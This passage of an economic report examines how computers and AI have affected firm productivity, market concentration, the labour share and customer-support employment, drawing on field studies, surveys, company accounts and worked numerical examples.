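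*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) provides more direct evidence that computers need complements. It combined records of computer equipment at about 300 large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work. Firms with more computers also tended to give teams more say over their work, employ more educated people and introduce more new products. Computers raised productivity more in firms that had also reorganised. Well-run firms may have done all of these things at once, so the study cannot prove that adding teams to a badly run firm would make its computers more productive. The pattern fits that of the electrified factories, where motors were more useful after the owner had changed the floor plan.

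### An early loss among manufacturers using AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the J-curve in American factories. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau on surveys for 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The AI they studied mostly predates ChatGPT. A typical use is a camera system that learns to spot defects too subtle for a human inspector to notice quickly. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, according to a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

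Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for many other plant characteristics. This may understate the loss because plants that expect to do well with AI are more likely to adopt it. A second estimate, meant to address this, used differences in whether a shortage of AI skills had held a plant back. It gave a productivity loss of about 44%.

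The 44% figure applies only to businesses that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills and might not have done so otherwise. It does not apply to digitally advanced manufacturers that would have adopted AI anyway. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, but the average effect was negative in a range of different calculations.

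McElheran and colleagues think these losses were mostly real. In the example of the 100 workers, the redesign caused no real loss, because the 6 missing units were an investment. But AI-using plants accumulated half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older plants also dropped some of the structured management practices that had made them productive, such as monitoring production targets, and this explains roughly half of their TFP loss. Suppose the new software in the example also kept interrupting the other 94 workers, so that they made only 90 units. Measured output would fall by 10%, of which 6 points would be investment and 4 would be lost production.

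Many of the adopters later did better. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with labour productivity growth about 2% higher between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they probably make adoption look safer than it was. The researchers also do not know what year each plant adopted AI, so they cannot tell how long the dip lasts.

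This is better evidence for the J-curve than national statistics, because it compares businesses that used AI with others in the same period. It may not apply to an office that subscribes to a chatbot, because an office has no production line to disrupt. Much of the loss fell on older plants, which supports the expectation that new firms will find AI easier to use than established firms will.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

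The changes in market structure began before the productivity boom. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) dates the rise in concentration in the United States and many other advanced economies to the early 1980s.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used US census records to measure how concentrated sales were within industries. In retailing, the four largest firms in the average industry made about 15% of sales in 1982 and about 30% in 2012. In manufacturing, the share rose from about 38% to 43%. Concentration also rose in wholesaling, finance, services, and utilities and transport.

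The labour share in American business fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016. Autor and colleagues found that the fall came mostly from sales moving towards firms whose labour share was already low. The labour share of the typical firm changed little.

Suppose an industry has one superstar firm, which pays 50% of its income to workers, and many ordinary firms, which pay 70%. If the superstar earns 20% of the industry's income, the industry's labour share is

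(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 70%) = 66%

If it grows until it earns 60%, the labour share is

(0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 70%) = 58%

The labour share has fallen by 8 percentage points, although no firm has changed how it divides its income.

Superstar firms have low labour shares partly because some of their workers are overhead. A retailer needs one team to write its stock-control software whether it has 10 stores or 1,000, so the team's wages are a smaller share of a larger company's income. Very productive firms can also set prices further above their costs. Autor and colleagues suggest that online search and foreign competition made it easier for customers to find the best offer, which moved sales towards the most productive firms. Consistent with this account, the labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, and those industries tended to have faster growth in patents and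 in output per worker.

Part of the fall in the labour share has other explanations. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the decline they studied to how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between wages and profits. They thought the leading explanation for the rest was the movement of labour-intensive production abroad.

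### Large firms in local markets

A restaurant meal or a medical scan has to be provided near the customer, and for most of the twentieth century this limited how large service firms could grow. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, argue that information technology eased this limit. One of their examples is the Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain that uses the same systems in every kitchen to plan staffing and predict how much food to buy.

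Suppose such a system costs $2 million a year to run and saves each restaurant $20,000 a year. A chain needs 100 restaurants to break even on the system, and the savings at each additional restaurant add to its profit. The chain therefore has a reason to open in towns it would once have ignored, while a single restaurant would save too little to justify building the system.

Employment records for 1977 to 2013 fit this account. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg found that the rise in national concentration came from services, retailing and wholesaling. Firms in the industries that became more concentrated grew by entering more local markets and did not grow much within each one. The largest firms expanded this way the most.

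National concentration can rise while local concentration falls. If 100 towns of equal size each have one separately owned hardware store, each store has 1% of national sales and all the sales in its town. If a national chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales, the largest firm's national share rises to 50%, while the largest share in each town falls to 50% and customers have two stores to choose from. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found this pattern in much of the US economy, and found that local concentration tended to fall when an industry's largest firm entered an area.

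Later work with census records has weakened that finding. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, agree that the average local concentration of employment fell between 1992 and 2017, but find that it rose within a given industry and county. They attribute the fall in the average to the shift of jobs from manufacturing, where a county often has one dominant employer, to services, where a county usually has many employers.

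This dispute is mainly about whether large firms gained power over their customers and workers. It is less relevant to whether the economy was restructured, because a chain that takes half the sales in 100 towns has changed which firm leads the industry, even if prices fall.

### Platforms

The internet also produced platforms, a kind of company with no close equivalent among the chains. A platform brings two groups together, such as buyers and sellers or advertisers and readers, and earns money from fees or advertising. It tends to grow because each group wants to be where the other already is. A seller gains little from a marketplace without buyers, so a new marketplace can struggle even if its software is better.

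At the end of 2019, the five most valuable American companies were Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon and Facebook. None of them existed in 1974. All five run large platforms, and several are now major suppliers of AI.

Platforms took over some of the work that other firms had done for themselves. In a letter to shareholders, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos reported that independent sellers' share of the goods sold on its site rose from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018. Many of those sellers pay Amazon to store and deliver their products as well as to display them. From 2006, Amazon also rented out computing power over the internet, so new companies no longer had to buy their own servers.

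### How much of this did computers cause?

As computers spread, trade with China also grew, American unions lost members, and regulators challenged fewer mergers. The economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon attribute much of the rise in American market concentration and profits to weak competition policy. In *How European Markets Became Free* (2018), they observe that European firms had access to the same technology, yet concentration and profits did not rise there as they did in the United States. If computers were the main cause, Europe should have seen a similar rise.

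Bajgar, Berlingieri and colleagues (2019) got a different result for Europe in *Industry Concentration in Europe and North America*. They treated companies under common ownership as a single firm and found that concentration rose in both regions between 2000 and 2014, though more in North America. So policy may explain part of the difference between the regions, while something they share explains the rise in both.

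Comparing American industries, Bessen (2020) found in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* that concentration rose more where firms invested more in their own software. Rivals cannot buy such software, Walmart's logistics system for example, the way they can buy a standard accounting program. The finding fits the technological explanation well, although some of the causation may run the other way, because large firms can afford more software.

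Information technology was very probably one of the main causes of the rise in concentration, and platforms could not have grown without it. Its role in the fall of the labour share is less certain, because trade, weaker unions and measurement could each account for some of the decline.

### What outlasted the boom

By 2015, output per hour was growing more slowly than it had before the boom, but the chains and platforms still led their industries and the labour share had not recovered. Productivity growth alone therefore did not capture computers' lasting effect on the economy. It depends on continued improvement, while a firm that has replaced its rivals can stay in the lead without improving much.

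The computer age therefore shows lasting changes in which firms lead and what firms buy from others. The labour share also fell and stayed lower, though it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to computers. Brynjolfsson and Unger note that computers automated many routine jobs with middling pay, and employment shifted towards better-paid and worse-paid work. Public institutions that depend on wages changed much less. Payroll taxes supplied roughly a third of US federal revenue in both the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s.

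## Customer support: from assisting staff to answering the customer

Computers let national chains copy a good system for staffing or stock control to every branch. In 2020 an American software company tried to copy the habits of its best customer-support staff, which are harder to write down. It gave support workers an AI tool that had learned from past chats with customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) measured the results and is still the best-known study of generative AI in a workplace. The tool ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT, so the study covers technology that is now old.

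### Passing on the best workers' habits

The company sells business software to small American firms. Most of the 5,172 support workers in the study were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions in text chats that lasted about 40 minutes on average, with most of that time spent finding out what was wrong. The AI tool followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, and they could ignore them.

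Workers got the tool at different times, partly because just two trainers ran all the introductory sessions. Within an average team, 5% of workers had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had the tool with colleagues who did not yet.

A simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. Workers who never got the tool resolved 1.7 problems an hour. Those who got it resolved 2.0 an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, so they were better from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker with their own earlier record and allowed for growing experience, which gave these estimates:

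| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of problems resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |

Chats per hour rose by more than the shorter chats alone would explain, because workers also handled more chats at once.

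Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most, resolving about 30% more problems per hour. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little.

The likely explanation is that the tool passed on what the best workers knew. Its makers trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It could then pick up skills that are hard to teach in a manual, such as knowing when to ask another question before suggesting a fix. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, because they kept some of their improvement when the software failed.

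Top performers followed the suggestions more closely over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. If they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

Over the months it covers, the study shows a productivity gain within existing structures. The researchers had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for labour. They warned that firms might later respond by hiring more novices, or by developing AI that replaced workers altogether.

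Experiments in other office work mostly found gains too. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) cites Noy and Zhang, who found that professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time and wrote better, and Schwarcz and colleagues, who found that law students using AI completed assignments 50% to 130% faster. Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week, though this is a correlation. Programmers also sped up in most experiments. But the task has to suit the model. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants using GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25% faster, but did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI on work beyond the model's ability. When researchers choose the task and provide training, novices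 tend to gain most, according to *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026). But when Otis and colleagues let 640 Kenyan business owners ask an AI adviser whatever they liked, strong businesses earned about 15% more, weak ones earned about 8% less, and the average effect was zero. Many of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their gains and failures may both be out of date.

### Why a 15% gain can become a 4% saving

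Suppose a company's support workers get 15% more done per hour. The same work then takes about 13% less time (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). If support makes up 30% of the company's labour costs, those costs fall by about 4% (30% × 13%). If labour is 60% of all its costs, total costs fall by a little over 2%.

In general,

saving in labour cost = s × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g))

where s is the task's share of labour cost and g is the gain in output per hour. However large g becomes, the saving cannot exceed s, which is 30% here.

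In a company with 1,000 equally paid employees, a 4% saving equals the pay of about 39 people. The company gets that money only if it employs fewer people or finds useful work for them in the time saved. Other steps may also hold up the work. A support worker who diagnoses a fault sooner may still wait two days for an engineer to repair it. The repair is then a bottleneck, a task that limits total output because nobody has sped it up and other tasks cannot replace it. Imas thinks such bottlenecks are one reason large gains in experiments have been slow to show up in wider statistics.

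A company that wants fewer support workers may not have to lay anyone off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a company with 300 support workers loses about 180 a year, and could cut 39 jobs in under three months by not replacing people who leave. Those cuts would not appear in counts of announced layoffs.

### When the system answers by itself

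By 2026 companies were also using language models to answer customers directly, which is automation rather than the augmentation the 2020 tool provided. If a driver asks a car insurer when a repair will be finished, such a system can look up the booking, reply, and change the appointment. It passes the chat to a person when it cannot help.

Automating replies can save more than assisting staff, but the share of work saved can be much smaller than the share of messages automated. Suppose the insurer receives 100 messages a day. Sixty are simple and take a person 5 minutes each, and forty are difficult and take 20 minutes each, for a total of 1,100 minutes. If AI answers all the simple ones, it handles 60% of messages but saves only 300 minutes, or 27% of the work. With support at 30% of labour cost, that saves about 8% of the total, twice the saving in the AI assistant example.

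The remaining staff would also look less productive. They would answer 3 messages an hour instead of about 5.5, because only the difficult ones would reach them. Problems resolved per hour, the measure in the 2020 study, is therefore a poor guide to their productivity once AI handles the easy cases.

Some companies that announced replacements later reversed them, at least in part. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring support staff again but kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It reversed the decision the next month and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed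 the jobs.

The software company Salesforce made a larger cut. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut 4,000 customer-service roles, explaining, "I need less heads" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Salesforce sells AI for customer service, so it had a commercial reason to attribute the cuts to AI.

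### What the outsourcing firms' accounts show

Many companies outsource their customer support. If AI were replacing support workers on a large scale, outsourcing firms should be losing business. Teleperformance, a French company now called TP, is one of the largest. Its core business grew by 2.7% in 2025, after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions, according to its *2025 Annual Results* (2026). On the same basis, revenue for the whole group fell by 1.7% in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 first half results* (2026).

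But customer care, Teleperformance's largest line of business, still grew slightly. The sharp fall was in "trust and safety", which is mostly checking social media posts for banned material. The company attributes that fall to automation and stronger competition. Without trust and safety, the group's revenue would have grown by 1.7%. So the filing shows AI displacing human work on a large scale in content moderation, but not yet in conversations with customers.

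In November, TP lowered its 2026 sales forecast from growth of between 0% and 2% to a fall of between 1.5% and 2.5%, citing poor conditions in the industry and a faster decline in trust and safety work, as ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026) reports. Concentrix, an American competitor, had cut its own 2026 forecast by about 1% in the summer, to between $9.93 billion and $10.03 billion. Its chief executive said that clients under financial pressure wanted automation and cheaper locations but were spending less overall, according to The Manila Times (2026).

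Moves to cheaper locations make an outsourcing firm's revenue hard to interpret. When a client moves its support from France to Egypt, the firm usually charges less for the same work, so its revenue falls even if the number of workers does not. Teleperformance lists such moves among the causes of its weak first half.

Teleperformance's savings target is also much smaller than some of the promises made for AI. The company expects its AI and efficiency programme to save €150 million to €170 million a year, or about 1.6% of revenue. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. The two figures measure different things, because much of Teleperformance's programme concerns its own overheads, but only Teleperformance's figure is a target in a company's financial results.

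Headcount is a more direct measure than revenue. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until the decline began, and it has fallen for eight straight quarters since. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow along with other office work. After ChatGPT's release, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, which makes a general slump an unlikely cause. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which may miss many call-centre workers, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentage.

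### The Philippines and India

The Philippines has more call-centre workers than any other country, and its industry was still adding jobs in 2026. The figures below come from *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the association of Philippine firms that provide information technology and business services to foreign clients. Call centres and related office services employ about nine in ten of the industry's workers.

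| Year | Workers (millions) | Growth in workers | Revenue ($ billions) | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8% | 32.5 | 10% |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8% | 35.5 | 9% |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7% | 38.0 | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.89 | 4% | 40.3 | 6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 3% | 42.3 | 5% |

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses the association's figures to argue that AI is increasing demand for this work, Rogelberg reports. Slok reasons that AI lowers the cost of each customer contact, so companies serve more customers through more channels, and the industry grows. He adds that between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

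National unemployment is too broad a measure to settle this. The Philippine industry employs only about 4% of the country's workers, so it could shrink noticeably while growth elsewhere kept unemployment low. The problem is greater in India, which has a far larger workforce. Teleperformance reports strong demand for offshore services from India, but one company's sales cannot show what is happening to Indian call-centre jobs as a whole.

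The Philippine jobs are better evidence, but many of them probably came from other countries. IBPAP estimates that the Philippines' share of the industry's workers worldwide rose from 15% in 2022 to 17% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 15%, the country would have had about 1.67 million workers in 2025, 6% more than in 2022 instead of 20% more. This is a rough calculation from rounded shares, but it fits Revelio's finding that the worldwide decline began in high-income countries. AI may help move jobs abroad, since the 2020 tool improved workers' written English.

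Revenue has grown faster than employment since 2025, as it would if each worker were getting more done. But revenue per worker is forecast to rise only from about $20,700 in 2022 to $21,800 in 2026, which is less than inflation. Either productivity has hardly changed, or clients have taken most of the benefit through lower prices.

The association itself has cut its targets for 2028. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue. In July 2026 it lowered this to 1.85–2.14 million workers and $43.3–50.5 billion, citing AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). At the lower end, the industry would employ fewer people in 2028 than it did in 2025. Because an industry association has an incentive to sound confident, its downgrade is more persuasive than a similar one from an outside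 forecaster would be.

### What the remaining staff do

As AI handles the simple messages, people are left with unusual problems and upset customers. These problems probably include topics with little past data. In the 2020 study, the tool made no suggestions on such topics, and workers had to manage alone. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that AI may not yet be able to handle some complex problems. But people can handle only so many cases before they tire, and a day of only difficult cases is probably more tiring than the mixture support workers used to get.

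Outsourcing firms are also selling other kinds of work. Teleperformance reports fast growth in data services for AI, in which people prepare and check the material developers use to build models. It is also expanding in back-office work and in sales and debt collection, where its fee depends on results.

In the Philippines, demand is moving from traditional call-centre work towards data analysis and project management, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. Much of the new demand comes from global capability centres, offices that multinational companies own and run themselves. These centres bring in about $32,000 in revenue per worker, compared with $20,000 in call centres and related services.

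Few call-centre workers move into the better-paid jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who changed jobs in middle-income countries went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), software or data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Which of the five signs moved

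By late 2026, AI had begun to restructure customer support rather than only make it more productive, and the restructuring of content moderation was further along. The clearest sign is that call-centre employment worldwide has fallen for two years while comparable office work has grown. The fall is only about 5%, however, and a recovery in clients' spending could reverse some of it.

Firms are starting to change what they do themselves and what they buy. Social media companies are buying less human moderation, and multinationals are doing more office work in their own centres abroad. The list of leading outsourcing firms has changed less. Teleperformance and Concentrix are still among the largest, though both have lowered their 2026 revenue forecasts since the start of the year.

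There is no clear evidence on how income is split between labour and capital. Teleperformance's profit margin before one-off costs was 13.6% in the first half of both 2025 and 2026, so its shareholders have not obviously gained at its workers' expense. The software company in the 2020 study gained a tool that contained some of its best workers' knowledge, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers earned more as a result.

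No change in public institutions that depend on wages can be traced to AI in customer support. Such a change might appear early in the Philippines, where the industry accounts for more than 8% of GDP, but wage tax revenue is unlikely to fall while the industry is still hiring.

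## What firms report: surveys and company accounts

Call centres are only one industry, and language models suit their work better than that of most other industries. To learn how AI has affected firms in general, economists have surveyed executives and studied company accounts. As of early 2026, most executives surveyed had seen no effect on their firm's jobs or productivity. Some studies of accounts find gains at firms that use AI, but their estimates vary, and some of the gains may have come at competitors' expense.

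### Executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University each ran one of the surveys. Most of the nearly 6,000 respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In the American and British surveys, recruiters confirmed respondents' positions by telephone, and respondents were not paid. In an early version of the paper, the researchers contrast this with paid internet surveys such as McKinsey's, where it is unclear whether respondents are really executives.

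AI adoption ranged from 59% of firms in Australia to 78% in the United States and averaged 69%. The survey question covered several technologies, including robots, driverless vehicles and older kinds of machine learning. The most common use was writing text with a language model, at 41% of firms.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. About 28% never used it at work, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. In a separate survey, American employees averaged 1.8 hours. If AI made those employees 25% faster while they were using it, they would get only about 1% more done in a 40-hour week, so large effects are unlikely at this level of use.

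| Effect of AI on the executive's own firm | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Share seeing no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |
| Share seeing no effect on employment | over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | about zero | −0.7% |

Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers turned these into averages by counting an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. The forecast depends heavily on the 7.5% figure, because the roughly 12% of executives who expect AI to raise productivity by more than 5% account for most of the expected gain. If their firms gained 15%, the average would be about 2.3% instead of 1.4%.

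A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. Annual growth in US labour productivity rose by 1.6 points during the computer boom. American executives, the most optimistic of the four groups, forecast a gain of 2.3% over three years, or about 0.8 points a year, which is about half the increase during the computer boom.

The expected effects were growing quickly, however. British executives answered the same questions in early 2025 and again around the end of the year, and their productivity forecast rose from 1.5% to 1.9% while their employment forecast fell from −0.8% to −1.4%.

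### Why executives expect fewer jobs than employees do

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 Americans on what they thought AI would do at their employer. Their answers are best compared with those of American executives only, because executives elsewhere expect smaller job losses on average.

| Expected effect over three years, United States | Executives | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |
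| Productivity | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Output (approximately the sum of the two) | +1.1% | +1.4% |

The two groups expect about the same growth in output, but they disagree about whether firms will achieve it with more workers or with more output per worker.

The researchers report this gap but don't test explanations for it. One plausible reason is that executives know their firms' hiring plans and employees mostly don't. British executives who expect job losses think about two-thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. A claims handler would notice if a colleague lost their job, but may never learn that the insurer had planned to hire two more. Employees may also be generalising from their own use of AI, which has so far mostly helped with parts of a job.

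The executives' forecast deserves more weight because they decide how many people to hire. Firms whose executives predicted faster growth for the year ahead have also tended to grow faster. But AI's effects over three years are much harder to predict than next year's sales. The forecast also leaves out jobs at firms that do not exist yet and jobs created elsewhere when customers spend the money they save.

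### Small subscriptions

A second survey gives a better idea of how much firms spend on AI. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, around the end of 2025. The median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, according to an earlier version of the paper. More than 40% of firms had spent nothing in 2025, most often because they thought the technology was too immature.

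Firms with at least 500 employees expected to spend a median of $300,000 on AI, compared with $12,500 for smaller firms. They expected to spend less per employee, at $258 compared with $357. Subscriptions, services and training make up more than half of the spending at large firms and about two-thirds at small ones. As a result, capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the productivity gain that these firms expect. Firms in the 1990s had to buy their own computers and software, while most firms using AI rent it from the few companies that build data centres.

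The finance chiefs' employment forecasts are similar to those in the four-country survey. Half said AI would not replace any roles at their firm, and 44% described at least some replacement. Large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while small firms expected almost no change. Baslandze and colleagues scaled these answers up to the whole economy and estimated a loss of about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of the total.

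### Perceived and computed gains

The same finance chiefs gave two different impressions of how much AI had raised productivity. When the researchers asked directly about output per worker, the average answer for 2025 was a gain of 1.8%. But the survey also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, which allows a second calculation:

computed productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

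If an insurer's finance chief thinks AI raised revenue by 1.5% and reduced employment by 0.5%, the computed productivity gain is 2%. On average, the computed gains were much smaller than the perceived ones.

| Average gain in output per worker due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived by finance chiefs | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Computed from revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because staff work faster or better before the extra revenue arrives, as in the productivity J-curve. As evidence, they note that the gain finance chiefs perceived in 2025 is about the same as the computed gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure is itself a forecast, and the same pattern would appear if finance chiefs were too optimistic.

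The gap could also persist. If an insurer's staff settle claims faster but the insurer sells no more policies and keeps all its employees, its finance chief can truthfully report that work takes less time even though revenue per worker has not changed.

Computed gains in 2025 were about 0.8 percentage points higher for firms that invested in AI to develop or improve products than for other investors in AI. The difference was the same for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better, but only 0.2 points for firms that wanted to reduce labour costs, which could be due to chance. This is the main evidence that AI's early gains came more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs.

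This evidence is fairly weak. Firms' motives and industries together explain only 6% of the variation in computed gains for 2025. The calculation also misses some savings. If an insurer uses AI to spend less on outside lawyers, its profit rises, but its revenue and headcount stay the same. Cost cutting mattered more at large firms. In the forecasts for 2026, firms that wanted more efficient production expected additional gains too.

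### Better firms adopt first

Executives who estimate AI's effect on their own firm have to imagine what would have happened without it, and some of their answers suggest they find this difficult. For example, British hotels and restaurants expect AI to reduce their employment by 1.8%, while expecting much smaller productivity gains than office-based industries do. Unless they expect productivity to rise by at least 1.8%, their answers imply that AI will reduce their output. These firms may be attributing to AI some job cuts they would have made anyway.

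Researchers can avoid relying on executives' judgement by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, but firms that adopt AI tend to be more successful already. In the British data, a firm with twice the output per worker of another was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, and one that paid twice the average wage was about 9 points more likely. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, had a median of 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with 424 at other public companies.

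This problem is called selection. If a well-run insurer was already 10% more productive than its rivals when it adopted AI, someone who simply compared them afterwards would attribute that 10% to AI.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for selection using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It predicts each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms. A German toolmaker may adopt AI because it has excellent managers, but those managers don't influence how many American toolmakers adopt it. Differences in productivity that follow the American rates are therefore less likely to reflect differences in management quality.

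By this method, AI raised the level of labour productivity by 4%, mostly at medium-sized and large firms. Firms that adopted AI did not reduce employment, and they paid higher wages. The gains also depended on complementary investment in software, data and training.

The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with what executives report. If 69% of firms had each gained 4%, the average gain would be about 2.8%, nearly ten times the 0.29% in the four-country survey. One likely reason is that firms adopting AI were also making other investments. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, so part of the 4% may be a return on equipment and software bought alongside AI. The method can also overstate the gain if American firms adopt AI fastest in industries where productivity is rising everywhere for other reasons. The 4% figure is probably too high for a firm that has only bought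 chatbot subscriptions.

### What companies tell investors

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search earnings-call transcripts from 13,331 listed companies worldwide between 2010 and 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using AI in two consecutive quarters. To deal with selection, they matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, profit margins and recent growth.

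| Adopters compared with matched companies, percentage points a year | Before ChatGPT's release | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Before ChatGPT's release, AI adopters' revenue fell relative to that of other companies, but they kept their staff, much like the manufacturers that became less productive after adopting AI. Since the release, adopters have hired more slowly, and their revenue per employee may have started to grow faster than that of other companies. Slower hiring accounts for about half of that improvement, so cost cutting seems to matter more at these companies than at the typical firm in the survey of chief financial officers.

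Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A company planning to cut costs may start talking about AI in the same quarter because investors like to hear about it. Its slower hiring would then look like an effect of AI. Companies that use AI without mentioning it to investors end up in the comparison group, which makes AI's effect look smaller than it is.

Statements in annual reports are somewhat more reliable, because American law prohibits materially misleading statements in them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the reports of the roughly 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and financial performance). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4 (they used AI in production and expected a financial result). The combined share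 was 21%, up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 in 2025 were technology firms. Among insurers, 61% scored 3 (they used AI in particular products or processes but didn't emphasise any effect on their finances) and none scored 5.

Yu and colleagues found no link between a company's score and its revenue per employee. Among technology firms, however, the average profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. This resembles a J-curve, but it compares different companies at different stages, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the differences. The top score goes to companies for which AI is central to financial performance, such as Meta. These companies may have high margins because they sell AI or advertising, which is weak evidence of what AI does for an ordinary firm that uses it.

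### Gains taken from rivals

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on one firm could be misleading about AI's effect on the economy. Suppose two car insurers each have 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. The first uses AI to find drivers whose policies are about to expire and wins $5 million of business from the second. Neither changes its number of employees or its prices, and the total number of insured drivers stays the same.

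| | Revenue before | Revenue after | Change in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that uses AI | $100 million | $105 million | +5% |
| Rival | $100 million | $95 million | −5% |
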